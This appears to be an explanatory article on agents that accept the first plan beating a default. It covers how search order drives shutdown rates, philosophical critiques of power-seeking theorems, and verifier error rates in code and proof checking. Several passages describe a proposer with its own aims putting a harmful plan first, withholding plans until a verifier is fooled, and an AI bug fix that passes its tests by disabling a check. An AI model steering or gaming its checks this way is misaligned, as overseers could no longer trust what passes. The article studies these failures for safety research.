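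A fixed search order can break the symmetry the theorem requires. Suppose the default is now Y, so the agent keeps running unless it accepts a plan to shut down. The table compares the earlier agent with two versions of this one.

| Shutdown | X | Y | Default shutdown, X offered first | Default Y, shutdown offered first | Default Y, X offered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown | Shutdown | X |
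| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | X | Shutdown | X |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Y | Y | Y |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | X | X | X |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | X | Y | Y |

With Y as the default, the agent shuts down in three of the six utility orders if it considers shutdown first, but in only one if it considers X first. The theorem's ratio of two to one fails when shutdown comes first, because the orders split evenly. Swapping the utilities of X and shutdown doesn't swap their places in the search, so the rule isn't symmetric.

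The effect grows with the number of outcomes. With 99 outcomes that require the agent to keep running, one of which is the default, a maximizer shuts down in 1% of the preference orders. A meliorizer that considers shutdown first shuts down in half of them, since shutdown only has to beat the default. If it considers shutdown last, the share falls to 1 in 9,900, because shutdown must be the best outcome and the default the second best. A meliorizer can therefore be much more or much less likely to shut down than a maximizer, depending on when it considers shutdown.

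The rule protects only if the order in which the agent considers plans stays fixed when the utilities change. A capable proposer might use the utility function to find high-utility plans and offer them first. The agent would then choose as a maximizer does, and the theorem's ratio would hold again.

### Do most utility functions matter?

The theorem counts possible utility functions, but designers choose one, or train an agent that ends up with one. Philosophers have mainly questioned whether the count is informative about a real agent. Their criticisms concern instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

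David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made five objections to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). One is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. If most utility functions lead to bad behavior, designers need to use some judgment in choosing one, but it doesn't follow that they will fail.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) kept two of the five objections and added a new one. The revised paper mostly addresses an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about maximizers, though Thorstad expects many of the points to apply to later versions.

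One of the objections Thorstad kept is that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and keeping options open is much less than that. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't make robbing a bank worthwhile, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law.

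This objection is especially strong when the default is shutdown. Designers build an agent to do something useful, so they want it to find a plan better than shutting down. A meliorizer that chooses another plan over shutdown may be working as intended. The danger is that it will later stop people from switching it off, and the three-outcome example includes no people who might try to do so.

The other objection Thorstad kept concerns how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorems imply that most utility functions favor going there. In the three-outcome example, replacing shutdown with three kinds of sheep-counting would mean that a maximizer chooses a harmless outcome in three fifths of the orders instead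 of a third.

If the trick works, designers have an easy fix. More plausibly, it fails because few goals that people give an agent would distinguish between kinds of sheep-counting, so a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem still applies when implausible utility functions are excluded, provided that the necessary rearrangements are among those left. But deciding which utility functions are plausible requires a separate argument.

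Thorstad's new objection is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many other crimes someone could commit against her, so most rearrangements of those values would favor a crime, but this doesn't make Thorstad lucky not to be a criminal. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values to outcomes at random.

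Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to adopt wildly mistaken goals. GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how an agent would behave, because the question made the harm obvious, whereas plan E passes the meliorizer's test because its side effect is missing from the utility function.

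### Choices made with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks what would follow if a superintelligent agent had random desires. The agent, called Sia, assigns a random value to every way the world could be. The values are independent of one another, and each is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below the same average.

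If Sia's desires are random, then in a single decision Sia is as likely to prefer any option A to an option B as to prefer B to A. The same applies when a meliorizer compares a plan with its default, so a meliorizer with random desires accepts the first plan it sees half the time, whatever that plan is. This matches the case of the meliorizer that considered shutdown first.

Gallow found three biases that arise even with random desires.

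- When Sia has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are more predictable.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- In a series of decisions, she is more likely to choose options that allow more choices later.

Gallow partly agrees with Turner and Tadepalli about the last bias, but denies that it amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she can play up to nine rounds, she has ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans would probably risk its life at once. It is also unclear whether a world without people would offer Sia more choices, since other agents often create decisions she would not otherwise face.

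The bias toward keeping desires doesn't weaken Armstrong's argument, because a satisficer that becomes a maximizer keeps its utility function and changes only its rule. The argument concerns one agent with one utility function, so criticisms of counting don't affect it either. It depends on which plans the proposer generates and which of them pass the agent's test.

Turner also came to doubt the value of this line of research. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner described having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. The 2022 theorem relies less on this idea than the earlier one did, since it also covers agents that don't maximize. But applying it to a trained agent still requires showing that changing the reward would redirect the agent from one outcome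 to another. Turner and Tadepalli argued that this holds in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but only speculated that it would hold for advanced agents in the real world.

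## How the order of search decides which plan is accepted

When several plans beat the default, a meliorizer accepts whichever one the proposer offers first. That is why a meliorizer that considers shutdown first is much more likely to shut down than one that considers it last.

Suppose the designers know three more things about each plan in the five-plan example, where the default is worth 10.

| Plan | Expected utility | Time to check | Steps of the default it changes | Share of people who would choose it |
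|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 minutes | 2 | 30% |
| B | 12 | 4 minutes | 3 | 45% |
| C | 15 | 3 minutes | 1 | 20% |
| D | 30 | 5 minutes | 4 | 4.9% |
| E | 100 | 1 minute | 5 | 0.1% |

Five orders of search then lead to different results.

- Random: if the proposer shuffles the plans, the agent takes E a quarter of the time, as before. If the proposer instead draws each plan as often as people would choose it, the chance of E falls to 1 in 700.
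- Cheapest first: the agent checks E first, because that takes only a minute, and accepts it.
- Closest to the default first: the agent takes C.
- Most human-like first: the agent takes B.
- An order chosen by a proposer with aims of its own: the proposer can get any plan except A accepted by offering it first.

Ordering plans by the effort needed to check them, their closeness to the default or their human-likeness protects the agent only if harmful plans tend to be hard to check, far from the default or unusual for people. A proposer with its own aims may deliberately put a harmful plan first.

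### Choice from lists

Economists usually model a choice as a pick from a set, which has no order. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies rules that pick one option from every ordered list. One of its examples is Simon's satisficer, which in their version takes the last option if none reaches its threshold. A meliorizer works the same way if the default always comes last.

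Their main theorem concerns a property called partition independence. Someone splits a list into two parts, picks an option from each, and then picks between the two winners. The result must be the same as picking from the whole list:

D(L₁ followed by L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂))

Rubinstein and Salant proved that a rule has this property exactly when it ranks the options, allowing ties, and picks one from the highest rank on the list. Within each rank, it must always take the first option or always take the last. A satisficer has only two ranks, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory option. A meliorizer's ranks are "better than the default" and "not better". Plans B to E are all in the higher rank, even though their expected utilities range from 12 to 100, so only their order decides which one is accepted.

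So adding a plan to the list either gets that plan chosen or changes nothing. A decoy can't make another plan look better to a meliorizer, whereas expensive items can make a shopper notice a cheap one among them. If the order is random, adding plans can't raise the chance that the agent picks a given existing plan. If the designers add 96 harmless improvements to the five plans and shuffle them all, the chance that the agent picks E falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100.

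This works only if the new plans don't affect the order of the old ones. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven numbered papers. Of the students, 79% chose the first paper and only 14% chose the fifth. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19% chose the first, middle and last papers (1, 4 and 7). In a list of nine, the fifth paper would be in the middle, so more students might choose it. If it were the best paper, adding two others could make it more likely to be accepted. A proposer that samples a long list by position could favor a plan in the same way.

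### How people search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people stop at the first option that is good enough. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions. An option worth $0 was selected at the start, and every other option was worth more. A meliorizer with that default would have taken the first option whose value it worked out.

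In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per choice. The failure rate ranged from 7% with ten short calculations to 65% with 40 long ones.

Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 76 students, to follow the search as it happened. They paid each student for whichever option was selected at a random moment within two minutes, which gave students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were consistent with switching only to more valuable options.

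The students also tended to stop once they found an option above a certain value. With short calculations, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for ten options and $15.54 for 40. With long ones, it was $6.36 and $10.84. These thresholds matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with short calculations and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. In Caplin and colleagues' model of optimal search, the best threshold depends on the effort of checking an option, not on the number of options. The students' higher thresholds for longer lists therefore look more like Simon's adjustable aspiration level than optimal search.

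About 53% of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom. They were less likely to find the best option the further down it was. In another experiment, 21 students saw calculations with one to nine operations on the same screen. They tended to start with the simple ones, even though they had been told that neither complexity nor position was related to value.

It was sensible for the students to save effort by starting with the options that were quickest to check, because a simple calculation was no more likely to mislead them than a long one. An agent's designers can't assume the same of plans, since a plan may be quick to check because its description leaves out most of its consequences.

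Position can affect a choice even when people compare options well. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices.

### Planners that can stop at any moment

In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that returns the best plan it has found so far whenever it is stopped. Computer scientists later distinguished these interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which are given a deadline in advance and need a plan ready only by then. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) explains that anytime algorithms suit problems where finding the optimal answer is impossible or not worth the effort.

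Suppose an anytime planner and a meliorizer both start with the default and check one plan per second, from A to E.

| Time | Anytime planner | Meliorizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Default (10) | Default (10) |
| 2 seconds | B (12) | B (12) |
| 3 seconds | C (15) | B (12) |
| 4 seconds | D (30) | B (12) |
| 5 seconds | E (100) | B (12) |

The anytime planner keeps searching until it runs out of time, so a longer deadline or a faster computer brings it closer to E, but the meliorizer still takes B.

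If the plans come in the opposite order, both have E after one second. The order matters for the meliorizer however much time it has, but for the anytime planner only if someone interrupts it before it has checked every plan. To get a moderate plan, the designers would have to control an anytime planner's deadline or a meliorizer's search order. A repeated meliorizer is an anytime planner if someone can interrupt it and use its current default.

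### Searching close to the default

Local search considers only small changes to the current solution, so it checks plans close to the default first. *First vs. best improvement* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2006) compared the two usual versions of local search on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program improved a route by replacing two of its legs with two others, a change known as 2-opt.

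When the program started from random routes, taking the first improvement it found gave shorter final routes on average than taking the best one. Taking the best improvement worked better when the program started from a route built by a simple rule, such as always going to the nearest unvisited city. Hansen and Mladenović suggested that adding one very short leg and one fairly long one is better than adding two short ones. A later change can easily remove the long leg, while two short legs are hard to remove even if they prevent a better route.

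Other researchers applied this finding to quite different problems. Aloise, Moine and colleagues (2024), in *First-improvement or best-improvement?*, found 37 works that repeated it, 13 of which relied on it to choose a method without testing the alternatives. They also criticized the original measure, which divided the difference between the two results by the first-improvement result. In a small example they gave, this measure favored first-improvement by 2.7%, but dividing by the best-improvement result favored best-improvement by 7%.

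Aloise and colleagues therefore divided by the objective value of the starting solution and ran about two million local searches on four problems: the travelling salesman problem, satisfying as many weighted logical conditions as possible, grouping points into clusters, and scheduling jobs on one machine to limit lateness. The table shows the share of statistical tests in which each version did significantly better. The rest were inconclusive.

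| Problem | Starting solution | First-improvement better | Best-improvement better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (2-opt) | Random | 92% | 4% |
| Travelling salesman (2-opt) | Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Logical conditions | Random | 88% | 2% |
| Logical conditions | Greedy | 25% | 75% |
| Clustering | Random | 86% | 10% |
| Clustering | Greedy | 60% | 35% |
| Scheduling | Random | 24% | 71% |
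| Scheduling | Greedy | 41% | 46% |

The 2006 finding held for the first two problems, but not for clustering from a greedy start or scheduling from a random one. The results also depended on what counted as a small change. When the program could replace three legs of a route at a time, first-improvement's share of wins from random starts fell from 92% to 54%.

A meliorizer that accepts one small change stays close to its default. If it repeats the search, these results give no general rule for whether it will end with a higher score by taking the first improvement or the best one. The outcome depends on the problem, the starting point and which changes count as small.

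### Proof order

Search order can determine what a proof-based agent does even if every proof is valid. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, showed this for a simple agent that follows a version of updateless decision theory and knows its own program. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, so it is a maximizer rather than a meliorizer.

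Suppose one action yields 5 and the other yields 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so if the axioms prove that the agent won't take the 10, they also prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". An agent that looks for a proof of 0 before other values for that action will record 0 and take the 5, which makes "I won't take the 10" true.

This reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem turns it into a proof. The axioms prove "if there is a proof that the agent won't take the 10, then it won't take the 10", so by Löb's theorem they also prove that it won't take the 10.

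Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it tries for each action. If the agent takes the 10 when there is a tie, the theorem gives the following results for these two actions.

| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

To guarantee the best choice whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it would record the highest payoff for that action. In the simplest case it would then take the action and contradict the proof, so no such proof can exist if the axioms are sound. Researchers call this strategy "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing because the agent deliberately limits what it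 can know about itself.

With only two actions, a meliorizer that records payoffs this way and defaults to the 10 makes the same choices. In the top row, it gives up a default worth 10 for a plan worth 5, even though its axioms are sound and its proofs valid. Fallenstein and Soares's design avoids this problem if its formula for expected utility doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do.

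### When the proposer knows more than the verifier

A proposer can also do harm by choosing when to suggest a plan. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft includes an example in which an action pays 50 if a coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. To a verifier that hasn't seen the coin, the action is worth

½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30

The action therefore passes a test that requires 20. But if the proposer has seen the coin and suggests the action only on tails, the action yields 10 every time the agent takes it.

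Suppose the agent also has a default that always yields 20. On heads it keeps the default and gets 20, and on tails it accepts the action and gets 10. It averages 15, so it would do better to ignore the proposer.

The verifier needs to estimate what the action is worth given that the proposer has suggested it. If the proposer always suggests the action on tails and does so on heads with probability h, then

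EU(action | suggested) = (50h + 10)/(1 + h)

This exceeds 20 only if h exceeds 1/3. A verifier given the value of h could protect the agent, but the designers would then have to know how the proposer behaves, and the appeal of a strict verifier was that they wouldn't need to.

In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the proposer receives the same observation that the expected utility formula uses, so it has no extra information about the coin. But a capable proposer may still be able to predict events that the world model treats as uncertain. If the model gives an event even odds and the proposer can work out the outcome, the agent has the same problem as with the coin.

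### Random plans and human-like plans

With random proposals, the danger depends on which plans the proposer is likely to draw. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger considered a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write down. He argued that if all we know about the plan is that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast computer emulations of whole human brains, then carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

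On this view, the danger comes from the plans and doesn't depend on whether an AI is self-aware. Achieving such a goal usually requires a lot of knowledge and probably a lot of power over the physical world. A plan that gains this power is dangerous unless something in it protects people, and choosing plans at random doesn't make that protection more likely.

The claim applies to a meliorizer if its proposer draws at random from all plans that can be written down and only plans that achieve the goal beat its default. The meliorizer then accepts a random successful plan, which is the case Bensinger describes. If nearly all successful plans are lethal, taking the first one is no safer than taking the best.

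The main reply is that a real proposer would draw from a very different distribution. Most random computer programs would crash, but we can infer little from this about the programs people use, because people write and select those with care. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggested imagining a random draw from simple systems that do well in training. That is closer to how developers produce AI, but it doesn't show that the systems would propose safe plans. The case for safety is stronger for a proposer that imitates people, because most people's plans for studying the brain involve laboratories and grant applications, and very few would kill everyone.

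Both sides need to consider the plans that succeed, not all the plans in the distribution. If L is the share of all plans that succeed and are lethal, and S is the share that succeed safely, then

P(lethal | success) = L/(L + S)

Suppose a proposer draws a million human-like plans. For a modest goal, 10,000 might succeed safely and one might succeed lethally, so an accepted plan has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lethal. For a goal far beyond anything people have achieved, perhaps one plan would succeed safely and one lethally. An accepted plan would then have a 1 in 2 chance of being lethal, although the share of lethal plans in the whole distribution hasn't changed. The quantilizer bound weakens for the same reason when few plans pass the test.

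Bensinger's claim and the reply can therefore both be right, since the claim is about extremely ambitious goals and the reply is most convincing for modest ones. The two conflict over whether human-like plans can achieve very ambitious goals while keeping the precautions people ordinarily take. If such plans can, S stays large compared with L even for hard goals.

Researchers could test this in simulated environments where the tasks get progressively harder and the score ignores side effects. They would draw plans from a model that imitates people, keep the ones that succeed, and count how many of those cause harm. If the harmful share stayed low as the success rate fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, that would support the reply, while a steep rise would support Bensinger. Repeating the test with a proposer that doesn't imitate people would show how much protection imitation provides.

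Carey's experiments with quantilizers on computer games come close to such a test, but they had mixed results and didn't measure how the harmful share changes as success becomes rarer. Even a better experiment couldn't safely include real plans on the scale Bensinger has in mind, so researchers would have to extrapolate from easier tasks.

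## How reliable the check has to be

Whatever order the plans come in, real verifiers sometimes accept a plan that is no better than the default and sometimes reject one that is better. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that a plan no better than the default passes, and the true acceptance rate, s, is the probability that a better plan passes.

### Why a good test can accept mostly bad plans

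Suppose 1% of proposed plans beat the default, and the verifier passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 random proposals, 100 beat the default, and 90 of those pass. Of the other 9,900, 495 pass. So 495 of the 585 plans that pass, or about 85%, are no better than the default, even though the verifier rejects 95% of such plans.

In general, with an acceptance share of p,

share of accepted plans no better than the default = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps)

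With s held at 90%, as in the table, cutting f from 5% to 0.1% lowers this share from 85% to about 10%. A verifier that works very well with one default can be useless with a better one, because a better default makes p smaller.

| Plans that beat the default (p) | False share if f = 5% | False share if f = 0.1% | Highest f that keeps the false share at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
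| 10% | 33% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 85% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 53% | 0.005% |

Each time improvements become ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate has to fall by about a factor of ten to keep up.

How much this matters depends on what the bad plans cost. If a real improvement gains G on average and a false one loses L, the agent does better than its default on average only if

f < psG / ((1 − p)L)

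With p at 1%, s at 90%, a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, f has to be below 2.3%. If the average loss is 200, the limit is 0.023%.

### Searching until something passes

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for language models that write many answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. On a single task, extra tries raise the chance that at least one answer passes but don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

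The danger of extra tries is clearest when no plan beats the default. The agent should then keep its default, but the probability that at least one of n independent checks passes a plan is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and fifty tries, the chance of wrongly accepting a plan is about 92%. Lowering f to 0.1% cuts that chance to about 5%. If the default is already the best plan available, an agent with no limit on its search is certain to replace it with one that is no better. High-confidence policy improvement avoids the problem by testing only one candidate. The calculation assumes fresh data for each check, since reusing one test over many rounds introduces further errors.

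### What a stricter test costs

Requiring a plan to beat the default by some margin lowers f, but it also rejects real improvements. Suppose that one plan in 100 has a true gain of 1 and the rest have a gain of 0, and that the verifier measures each plan's gain with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1.

| Measurements per plan | Margin | f | s | False share | Plans examined per acceptance |
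|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% | 26% | 95% | 19 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 84% | 850 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.1% | 82% | 11% | 110 |

Raising the margin makes the agent examine about 45 times as many plans, and most of those it accepts are still no better than the default. Averaging 16 measurements takes about twice as many measurements in total as a single test with the raised margin, but it reduces the share of accepted plans that are no better than the default to 11% if the errors are independent.

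In Iyengar's results, an agent that fixes reported software bugs resolved 32.5% of them with one attempt each. When a language model first screened the fixes and discarded those it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the screening removed correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the strictness using a small labelled sample, used no screening when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. However, the scoring counts a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, so it measures the loss from rejecting correct fixes but not the harm prevented by rejecting wrong ones.

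### The optimizer's curse and the satisficer's curse

Even a verifier whose estimates are right on average will overrate the plans it accepts. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler called one form of this the optimizer's curse. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth that much less than estimated. With 30 options, the average gap is about 2.

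Some of the other numbers in the 2006 paper came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) replaced them but did not change the main pattern, which is that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart.

Stopping early doesn't remove the bias. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, showed that people also overvalue an uncertain option on average when they choose it because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. This happens because overestimated options are more likely to pass the threshold. Marks considers the satisficer's curse the most general of these curses, which include the winner's curse in auctions.

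The two biases are easy to compare if plans' true gains over the default and the verifier's errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any estimated gain is then real.

| Rule | Estimated gain | True gain | Chance that the plan is worse than the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Best of 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 3% |
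| Best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.1% |
| First that seems better than the default | 1.13 | 0.56 | 25% |
| First that seems better by at least 2 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 4% |

The maximizer's overestimate grows with the number of plans it compares, while the meliorizer's overestimate depends on its margin, no matter how long it searches. But the maximizer also gets the best plans here, so a large overestimate doesn't by itself mean the choice is bad. It can mean that if a few plans have much larger errors than the rest, as plan E does.

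The bias harms a meliorizer most when the default is good. Suppose the average plan is worth 2 less than the default and everything else is as before. The first plan that seems better then has an average estimated gain of 0.64 but an average true gain of −0.68, so the agent would do better to keep the default.

The remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value of a typical plan before comparing it with the default, as hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler used this analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. In this example, the adjustment amounts to a margin of 2. The true gain then averages 0.21, but only about one plan in 430 passes, down from one in 13.

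### Resampling a language model until its code passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran the closest direct experiment. They had language models keep writing short programs until one passed a set of tests. If nothing passed within the limit, the model submitted nothing and scored 0, so it was in effect a meliorizer with a default worth 0.

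The tests came from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which have later versions with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the later tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One HumanEval problem required a program to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

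Researchers generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and tried different limits on the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one that passed the check lost between 0 and 8 points. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with computing treated as free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many tries they had.

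The accepted programs also got worse as the number of attempts rose, which seems to conflict with Iyengar's formula. This happened because the problems varied in difficulty. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard ones, where correct programs were rare. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a p of 50% and the other half a p of 1%, with f at 5% and s at 90%. Then about 14% of the plans it accepts on the first try are no better than the default, compared with 81% of those it accepts on the tenth.

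Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% to be false positives when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions found far fewer false positives, at most 24% and 13% in the hardest group. An agent that relied on either of them to measure its verifier's errors would have underestimated them by half or more.

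A meliorizer could therefore treat a long search as evidence against the plan that finally passes, and raise its standard as the search goes on. Simon's satisficer instead lowers its aspiration level when it finds few good options.

### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

The same problem exists in larger programs. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined fixes by three AI tools for real bugs in open-source Python software. All the fixes had passed the scoring tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the bug themselves. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed.

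They then had a language model write tests to tell each fix apart from the developers' own. The tests showed a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the accepted fixes. A difference isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these fixes by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all accepted fixes were incorrect.

In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in a certain mode. The AI's fix switched off the check in that mode. This removed the false errors, but the program then also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. A proposer can pass an incomplete test this way without intending to deceive.

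The 11% is the share of accepted fixes that are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong fixes that are accepted, and the two can move in opposite directions. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the more accurate the model, the more often its wrong programs passed. Stronger models still had a smaller share of wrong programs among those that passed, because they wrote fewer wrong programs. If every correct program passes, a model that is right 10% of the time with a false acceptance rate of 1.5% will have errors in about 12% of its accepted programs. For a model that is right 90% of the time with a false acceptance rate of 31%, that share is about 3%.

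This advantage disappears when the strong model works on hard problems. If only 1% of its programs are right and 31% of its wrong ones still pass, about 97% of the programs that pass are wrong. Designers therefore can't measure a verifier's reliability once and rely on the result after they upgrade the proposer. If the verifier gives scores, they can adjust the threshold. Iyengar compared 19 scoring systems using two models. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model got more wrong answers past 16 of the systems than the weaker one did. After the thresholds were re-tuned so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, it did so for only 9.

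### Verifiers that share a blind spot

If two verifiers each pass 5% of bad plans and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of bad plans pass both. If they make the same errors, 5% still pass both.

Language models used as judges often make the same errors. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to math problems from MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. A majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers and 95.5% of correct ones, compared with 50.7% and 93.1% for a single call.

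Extra votes make accepted answers less reliable whenever they increase f by a larger factor than s. Here f rose by 5.2% and s by 2.6%, so the votes made accepted answers slightly less reliable overall, although the average across individual problems hardly changed. Voting helped on GPQA, a set of science questions, where it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

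More tests don't help much either if they all rest on the same mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a language model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs, and some of the problem descriptions contained a false premise. Going from 5 tests to 30 made no difference to the rate of avoidable wrong choices on one set of problems and lowered it by only about 2.6 percentage points on another, because the added tests were based on the same false premise.

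If a meliorizer's proposer and verifier come from the same model or learned from the same data, the verifier will tend to miss the proposer's mistakes. This can happen even when the proposer isn't searching for plans that the verifier would wrongly accept.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof checker comes closest to a false acceptance rate of zero. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. If f is zero, every accepted plan is better than the default, however rare improvements are and however many plans the agent tries.

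AI has made such proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

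The proofs show that programs built from these libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, and every input smaller than 64 MB. Ordinary testing could not cover that many inputs. But the proofs apply only to programs that run as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of the real Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs. For example, a library could unpack a file incorrectly without crashing and still satisfy the proved property.

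The choice of processor is a limitation. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Leip's firm, Zellic, and its partner V12 have since published a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of one Linux program on x86.

A valid proof can also be about the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker can't tell whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people want. Both work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but they also cite academic studies. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed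 every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the code.

Another of their examples is the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). An AI system that translates mathematics into formal language added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim's premise can never be true and the false claim becomes provable. In a separate study, the software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

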